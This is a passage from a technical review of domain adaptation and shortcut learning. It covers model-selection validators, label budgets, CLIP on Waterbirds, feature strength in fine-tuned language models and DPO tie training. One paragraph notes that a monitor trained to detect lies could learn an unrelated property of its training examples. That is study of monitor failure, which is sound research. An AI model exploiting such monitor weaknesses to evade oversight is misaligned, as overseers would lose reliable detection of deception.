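- InfoMax is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy. It rewards confident predictions that are spread over the classes.
- Soft neighbourhood density (SND), from Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, compares the predicted probabilities for each target image with those for every other. A softmax turns the similarities S into weights P_ij ∝ exp(S_ij/0.05), and the score is the average of −Σ_j P_ij ln P_ij. It is high when each image has many near-identical neighbours.
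- BNM, one of Musgrave and colleagues' validators, arranges the predictions in a table with one row per image and adds up the table's singular values. The sum is large when predictions are confident and varied.
- ClassAMI, another of theirs, clusters the features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes.

The table shows the results of applying each validator to the two classifiers, assuming 1,000 target images, features that encode only what the classifier uses, and DEV without its variance correction.

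| Validator | Assumption | Better score | Signal | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Domains are similar | Higher | 90% | 95% |
| Importance-weighted error | Same p(y given input) | Lower | 34% | 16% |
| DEV | Same p(y given features) | Lower | 10% | 5% |
| Entropy | Confident means correct | Lower | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| InfoMax | Confident and varied means correct | Higher | 0.37 | 0.49 |
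| SND | Neighbours share a class | Higher | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| BNM | Confident and varied means correct | Higher | 40.2 | 42.5 |
| ClassAMI | Clusters are classes | Higher | 1 | 1 |
| True target accuracy | | | 90% | 50% |

None of the validators ranks the classifier that uses the signal above the one that uses the shortcut. Entropy, InfoMax and BNM rank the shortcut classifier higher because the shortcut was more reliable in the source domain, which made that classifier more confident. If both classifiers were completely certain of every prediction, these three would rank them equally, as the other validators do.

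SND and ClassAMI each score the two classifiers equally because each feature sorts the target images into two tidy clusters. A small change can break the tie in favour of the shortcut classifier. If 20% of the target images had one value of the shortcut and 80% the other, as with the backgrounds in the invented bird example, the shortcut classifier's SND score would rise to 6.41, because SND is higher for larger clusters.

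A validator is also unreliable if the method already optimizes the quantity the validator measures. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) reports that selecting models by part of their own adaptation objective led to degenerate solutions.

### The "reality check" of 2021

For years, most research avoided this problem by using target labels. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) examined 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021. Of the 35 with official code, 33 used target labels in that code to select models. In six papers, the stated validators needed no target labels, but the code for five of the six used target labels.

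They then reran algorithms from 20 papers, trying the same number of random settings for each. Even when they used target labels for tuning, the differences were modest. On Office-Home, source-only training averaged 62.6%, DANN 65.7% and the best method, MCC, 69.8%. DANN beat source-only training by 3.1 points, compared with 11.5 points in the SPA++ results, where the source-only baseline was much weaker.

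Selecting a model with a validator often lost more accuracy than the difference between algorithms. On the transfer from clip art to photographs, the best model reached 75.3% accuracy, but InfoMax selected one with 66.9%. On all eleven transfers tested, SND selected models that did no better than guessing, probably because those models predicted the same class for every image. Saito and colleagues had reported that SND came close to the best choice in 80% of their cases, but warned that it fails if a model gives every target image the same output.

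The 2022 study tested validators on a million saved models from ten algorithms and 31 transfers. Source accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms, including DANN. On DomainNet, however, it in effect always chose the network from before DANN's adaptation began, because that network had the highest source accuracy. This wiped out an average gain of about 7 points. The best combination of algorithm and validator was MCC with ClassAMI, which lost 2.3 points on average compared with selection by target labels.

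These shifts are mostly changes of style, so the losses occurred without a planted shortcut. The practice of using target labels to select results has also continued. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that all the competing methods in one of its comparisons reported their best accuracy as selected with the target labels.

### Choosing an algorithm for medical images

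Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, choose the algorithm and its settings together. They studied seven transfers, five between sets of brain scans (detecting Alzheimer's disease) and two between sets of chest X-rays (detecting pneumonia). For each transfer they trained nine algorithms with three values of λ and saved 50 models per run, which gave 1,350 candidates. Their selection method has three steps:

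1. Each of 13 validators picks its favourite model from each algorithm.
2. The average of these models' predictions gives a reference label for every target image.
3. The candidate that agrees best with the reference labels, averaged over the classes, wins.

The selected models had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator, DEVN, and 90.8% for selection with target labels. Forming the reference by averaging all the candidates gave 83.0%, so about half the improvement over DEVN came from agreement alone.

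Agreement is a useful guide when the candidates make different mistakes. If most of them rely on the same shortcut, the reference labels will reflect it. In the worked example, a shortcut classifier would then match the reference labels on every target image, while a signal classifier would match them on only half.

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), a larger companion study of eleven medical transfers, found no consistently reliable validator. On one transfer between two types of retinal image, BNM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy among models from one algorithm and −0.42 among models from another. Across the eleven transfers, the best available model averaged 84.5%, but the selected models would have averaged only 78.2% even if someone had known in advance which validator would do best on each transfer.

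They also tried selecting with a few target labels. Selecting with five labelled brain scans, or with 1% of the target validation images in the other datasets, gave 74.8%. Using 25 scans, or 5% of the images, gave 79.5%, slightly better than the best validator chosen in hindsight.

### How papers on broken correlations tune their methods

Studies of broken correlations often rely on target labels as well. Lee and colleagues, who developed DivDis, point out that earlier studies tuned their methods on labelled target data. The OoD-Bench study selected settings on the test domain, and Kim and colleagues used ten labelled target images per class. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, several methods that train without group labels still need validation data that are labelled by group or balanced across groups.

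Reported gains therefore often show what a method can achieve with good settings, which a user without target labels may be unable to find. Kim and colleagues' method, for example, lost 4 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA when they tuned it without target labels. Tuning with target labels can also favour complicated methods over source-only training, because more settings give more chances to find a version that scores well on those labels.

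Experimenters can choose a method without target labels by validating on a whole labelled domain held out from training, as WILDS 2.0 did with hospitals. This helps against a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the held-out domain. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape in both training sets, so a model that uses colour outscores one that uses shape whichever set is held out, but then fails on the test set.

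### How many target labels are enough?

Suppose two classifiers for a two-class problem disagree on a share r of target images, and their accuracies differ by Δ. Someone tests both on the same n randomly chosen, labelled target images. The measured difference has an average of Δ and a standard error of √((r − Δ²)/n). The better classifier comes out ahead about 95% of the time if Δ is 1.64 standard errors, which requires

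n ≈ 2.7 (r − Δ²) / Δ²

In the worked example, r is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4, so n is about 6. An exact calculation, with ties decided by a coin toss, gives 94% for six labels and 96% for seven. The table compares this example with two harder cases and with labelling only the images on which the classifiers disagree.

| Classifiers | Disagreement r | Difference Δ | Random labels | Labels on disagreements |
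|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 90%, shortcut 50% | 50% | 40 points | 7 | 3 |
| Signal and shortcut conflict on few images, signal right on 80% of them | 10% | 6 points | About 70 | 7 |
| Two similar models | 10% | 2 points | About 670 | About 65 |

A few labels are therefore enough to detect a shortcut that fails badly, but ranking two similar models takes hundreds. This helps explain why the results were modest when labels from only 25 brain scans were used to rank many candidates, since some candidates would score well by luck.

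Choosing carefully which images to label reduces the number of labels needed. CODA, the method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025), starts from the candidate models' consensus and repeatedly requests the label that should reveal most about which model is best. It found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of 26 tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%.

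CODA did poorly on CivilComments. Over the first 100 labels, the model it selected was on average 3.2 points less accurate than the best one, compared with 1.4 points for random labelling. Labelling the comments on which the candidate models' average prediction was most uncertain reduced the gap to 0.1 points. Kay and colleagues attribute the failure to unequal class frequencies and biased models.

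Musgrave et al. and You et al. both argue that anyone who has target labels should train on them rather than use them for selection. But when the shift breaks a shortcut, selection can be the better use. Choosing a DivDis head with four target labels gave better results than adding 128 to ordinary training.

Choosing a candidate by its overall accuracy on labeled target examples can also favor one that does poorly on a minority class. The most accurate candidate on CivilComments classified 98% of majority-class comments correctly but only 54% of minority-class comments. Someone who cares about the minority class would have to compare the candidates on that class separately. If it makes up a tenth of the target data, ten randomly chosen examples will include only one from that class on average.

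## Do large pretrained models change the picture?

Large pretrained models help a great deal when only the style of the images changes. Their features also describe the object well enough to classify it, but a classifier trained on those features can still rely on a spurious correlation. For example, a classifier trained on features from CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5% on the version of Waterbirds in which every source bird is on its usual background.

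Of the results below, only those on CLIP-based UDA and test-time adaptation use unlabelled target data. The others concern training or prompting alone.

### CLIP on the standard benchmarks

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs get similar features. It can classify an image without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a mug" for each class, and CLIP compares the image's features f with each prompt's features t_k:

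probability of class c = exp( cos(f, t_c)/τ ) / Σ_k exp( cos(f, t_k)/τ )

The constant τ controls how confident the predictions are.

*Unified Modality Separation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP using labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Its method, UniMoS++, keeps CLIP's networks fixed and splits each image's features into two parts. It classifies one part by comparing it with text prompts and the other with an ordinary classifier, then combines the predictions. Training uses pseudo-labels for the target images and a discriminator that helps align each part between the domains. The table compares the average accuracy (%) of UniMoS++ with the earlier SPA++ results, using ResNet-50-type networks on Office-Home and ResNet-101-type networks on VisDA.

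| Method | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only training, without CLIP | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| SPA++, without CLIP | 77.2 | 88.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 71.8 | 84.4 |
| UniMoS++ | 78.0 | 88.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP uses no source labels, yet it is 26 points more accurate than source-only training on Office-Home and 32 points more accurate on VisDA. Adaptation adds another 6 points on Office-Home and 4 on VisDA. With a larger image network, ViT-B, zero-shot accuracy on Office-Home is 82.4% and UniMoS++ reaches 86.8%. CLIP's training data probably included many drawings and product pictures, so these styles may not be new to it. Clip art is still difficult, and UniMoS++ with ResNet-50 reaches 59% to 60% on it, slightly less than SPA++.

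UniMoS++ relies on alignment and self-training, so it could fail in the same ways as older methods when a correlation breaks. Li and colleagues tested it on Office-Home, VisDA, two versions of DomainNet and three image tasks from WILDS, but not on Waterbirds or CelebA. More recent work uses similar benchmarks. *ProS2T* (2026), which adapts models without the source data, covers Office-Home, VisDA and part of DomainNet. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes Office-Home, PACS and VisDA.

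The weaknesses of entropy described earlier also affect test-time adaptation of CLIP. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar, 2026) shows them in methods that keep the most confident predictions among several crops of an image. *CAMA* (2026) shows them in entropy minimisation, which can end in collapse. Neither study tested a shift that breaks a spurious correlation.

### CLIP on Waterbirds and other shortcut datasets

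*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) measures how CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 perform on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) when 95% or 100% of the training birds appear on their usual background.

| Classifier | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
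| Linear classifier, then fine-tuning | 72.6 | 23.8 | 70.3 | 19.4 |
| Last layer retrained with balanced groups (DFR) | 91.3 | – | 92.2 | – |

When the training set had no exceptions, training on it gave lower accuracy than using no training images. The accuracies were also no better than the 33.4% that Roder and Schweighofer reported for source-only training on a source without exceptions. Yet DFR, which retrains only the last layer on examples from all four groups, exceeded 91%. Evidently the features contain enough information about the bird, but the classifier uses them poorly.

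Zaazou and Thomas found the same pattern when they classified people in photographs by gender, using source data that showed the women in kitchens and the men on construction sites. Training a linear classifier on this data lowered worst-group accuracy from 48.3% to 5.3% with CLIP and from 64.2% to 9.3% with SigLIP 2.

Zero-shot classifiers can rely on shortcuts learned in pretraining, even though they never use the Waterbirds training set. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), removing background concepts from CLIP's features improved zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%, so the background caused a good part of the errors.

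On CelebA, CLIP often relies on gendered facial features such as the eyes or nose when it predicts hair colour, according to earlier work that *SegDebias* (2025) cites. The problem seems milder than on Waterbirds. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, *SAGE* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 68% to 78% on CelebA and 41% to 48% on Waterbirds, depending on the zero-shot method.

Some corrections for zero-shot CLIP need more than a prompt. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses 56 reference images from each group for Waterbirds, and the whole training set contains only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A user with only unlabelled target images could not supply these reference images.

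Tests on natural photographs are harder to interpret. CounterAnimal compares animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on ice, with the same animals in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their backgrounds and found that the accuracy gap between the two groups hardly changed for some CLIP models, staying at about 6 or 10 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the gap to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species.

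Newer models that answer questions about images also fail on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects questions where a misleading attribute accompanies the wrong answer. The best models scored 37.9%, 3.2 points below chance, and every model did at least 35 points better on comparable images without the attribute. Accuracy below chance suggests that the collection concentrates on known failures, so it does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The results also cover only models from 2025 or earlier. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed target sounds with unrelated background noise and found that large pretrained audio models also lost accuracy when the pairing changed.

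### Why a linear classifier follows the background

Zaazou and Thomas offer a partial explanation. They pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds, and compared CLIP's features for each composite with the sum of its features for the object and the background alone. The average cosine similarity over 300,000 composites was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.75 for a network trained on the labels of a large version of ImageNet. To a good approximation, then,

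features of the picture ≈ features of the object + features of the background

Suppose the type of bird moves the features by +a or −a in one direction, and the background moves them by +b or −b in another. Under complete correlation, the source contains only waterbirds on water at (a, b) and landbirds on land at (−a, −b). The linear classifier that separates them by the widest margin has weights proportional to (a, b). It therefore gives a waterbird on land, at (a, −b), the score

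a × a + b × (−b) = a² − b²

If the background's contribution, b, is larger than the bird's, a, the score is negative and the classifier calls the bird a landbird. Better pretraining helps here only if it increases the bird's contribution relative to the background's. Examples from all four groups would let the classifier rely only on the bird.

Zaazou and Thomas use the additive structure to remove the background before training the classifier. Their method, BAP, has two steps:

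1. Paste each object onto many random backgrounds and average CLIP's features for the composites. The object's contribution stays the same, while the backgrounds average out to something close to a constant.
2. Fine-tune the image network so that every composite of an object has features close to that object's average.

Under complete correlation, an ordinary linear classifier on the new features reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2. Training on the same composites with class labels but without the averages gave 71.4% and 76.8%, so exposure to varied backgrounds explains only part of the gain.

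The Waterbirds test favours BAP, because BAP builds its composites from the same collections of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds. But BAP also improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on CounterAnimal's natural photographs. It uses no target images but does need cut-out objects, though 50 were almost enough on Waterbirds. Like AutoBackSwap, it cannot help when the shortcut is part of the object, as in CelebA.

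### Describing the target in words

A text prompt can also describe a target for which no images are available. Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*, use this to create artificial training features. If the source contains photographs of puffins and the target will contain paintings, the user supplies the descriptions "a photo of a puffin" and "a painting of a puffin". The difference between their text features gives a direction from photographs to paintings. The method, LADS, trains a small network g to move image features in that direction:

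domain loss = 1 − cos( g(f) − f, t_painting − t_photo )

This loss alone removes some information about the class. LADS therefore adds a second loss, which is small when CLIP's zero-shot classifier still assigns the moved features to the correct class:

total loss = α × domain loss + (1 − α) × class loss

LADS then trains a linear classifier on the original and moved features together.

For Waterbirds, the direction depends on the image. CLIP classifies each background as forest or water, and LADS moves the features towards the other one, which creates features for the missing groups. If object and background features simply add together, subtracting "water" and adding "forest" should leave the bird unchanged. The method needs no background labels, but the user must suspect that the background is the problem.

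When trained on bird photographs and tested on paintings, LADS reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for an ordinary linear classifier and 54.4% for zero-shot CLIP. On DomainNet, zero-shot CLIP did better than LADS on the unseen styles. LADS improved more on standard training when the source contained a shortcut. In versions of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST where the spurious feature was perfectly correlated with the label in the source, LADS was almost twice as accurate on the unseen domain as fine-tuned models. It only roughly matched zero-shot CLIP there, but unlike CLIP it also had the source accuracy of a fine-tuned model.

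Dunlap and colleagues advise against LADS when CLIP is poor at recognising the classes or domains, or when nobody can describe the shift in words. A difference between two hospitals' scanners might be hard to describe, for example. Language models can help to list possible shifts. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) asks GPT-3.5 to name visual styles that the training data might lack.

LADS never uses target images, so it is a form of domain generalisation. The description specifies which combinations to prepare for, but not how common they will be.

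### Which feature does a language model learn?

The same ambiguity arises in text classification. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model classified these passages by language, although classifying by code or prose would have fit the training labels equally well.

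The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features, including formality, the use of metaphor and whether a passage contained a false claim. They trained on 663 pairs of features, with the correlation running in each direction. For every pair, they measured the margin by which one feature won, which is the average log-odds that the classifier gave to that feature's answer on the two unseen combinations. A single number s for each feature, its strength, predicted the margins well:

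margin of language over code ≈ s(language) − s(code)

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language had a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2, the difference of 3 would give odds of about 20 to 1 for the answer based on language. When the researchers left out one pair at a time and estimated the strengths from the rest, they predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, which are linear classifiers on the model's internal activations.

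A feature's strength for a probe correlated closely with how far the feature moved the average activations, much as the larger of a and b wins in the bird example. The correlation was weaker for fine-tuning. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A monitor trained to detect lies could therefore learn some other property of the training examples, a risk that also motivated the measurement tampering test.

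Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it but barely affected a probe. The prompt adds information that the labels lack, without any unlabelled target data. However, a feature's strength is not always fixed. When the researchers reversed the correlation between a passage's mood and its confidence, the fine-tuned model switched from learning mood to learning confidence. AI agents did most of the implementation, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but was about 80% confident in the overall account.

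### Why preference training can leave weight on a shortcut

Companies often train language models on pairs of responses, where annotators have marked which one they prefer. If the preferred responses tend to be longer, the model can learn to favour longer responses. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this happens under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains directly on such pairs.

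They assume that the model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Some are causal, meaning that they determine the response's quality, and others are spurious. Let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and θ the change in the weights during training. The loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β θ·d), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. They also assume that β θ·d stays small, which allows them to solve for the weights. With one causal feature c, such as content, and one spurious feature s, such as length, the weight on length is

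θ_s = (2/β) × (S_cc μ_s − S_cs μ_c) / (S_cc S_ss − S_cs²)

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average differences in content and length, and each S is the average product of two differences. These are properties of the training distribution, so more data from that distribution makes the estimate of θ_s more precise but does not bring it closer to zero.

The weight on length can be zero in some cases, which is why Moya and colleagues call it only "generically" nonzero. Suppose S_cc = S_ss = 1, S_cs = 0.5 and μ_c = 0.10. If μ_s is 0.05, the numerator is zero and length gets no weight, because it predicts the preferred response only through its correlation with content. The weight is also zero if annotators' choices follow the same logistic formula as the loss and depend on content alone. So even if length correlates with quality, it gets weight only when it helps to predict the preferred response beyond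 what the model's content features already predict, perhaps because those features capture content imperfectly. With μ_s = 0.08, for example, the weight on length is 0.08/β, half the weight on content.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. They label one response in each tie as preferred at random. If the model's scores for the two responses differ by a margin m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

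−½ [ ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m) ]

The responses have the same causal features, so only the spurious weights contribute to the margin m. The loss is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.81 when m is 1 and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes the margin towards zero.

The table applies their formula to the example with μ_s = 0.08. It gives the weights in units of 1/β.

| Training pairs | Content | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.160 | 0.080 |
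| 25% ties, with ordinary differences in length | 0.172 | 0.055 |
| 25% ties, with five times the average squared difference | 0.188 | 0.025 |

Ties with larger differences in length reduce the weight on length more, and the weight on content rises slightly. The general theorem requires another technical condition on the data.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on linear models, where the results matched the theory, and on neural networks. A neural network's accuracy under a reversed correlation levelled off at about 25% however many ordinary pairs they used, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties. They also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's quality, while attributes such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with it.

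| Accuracy, % | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The model trained with ties had more data, but the kind of tie also mattered. When the researchers added the same number of ties between options that differed little in the irrelevant attributes, accuracy under the reversed correlation was only 77%. The main weakness of the evidence is that the preferences were synthetic and the researchers knew which attributes were irrelevant, which made suitable ties easy to find.

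Two later studies build on the method. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) selects the ties on which the current model's scores differ most, since a tie with a margin of zero has no effect. This reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection, with fewer ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the style that the ordinary pairs favour, weighted so that the average difference in style is zero at the start of training. This requires knowing which style to counteract, whereas random labels can reduce the weight on any spurious feature that differs within the ties.

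Tie training is not UDA, because marking two responses as equally good is a form of labelling. Unlabelled responses from the target could show how often long answers occur there, or how length relates to other measurable features, but not whether a long answer and a short one are equally good. Someone has to judge that before the pair can be used as a tie.
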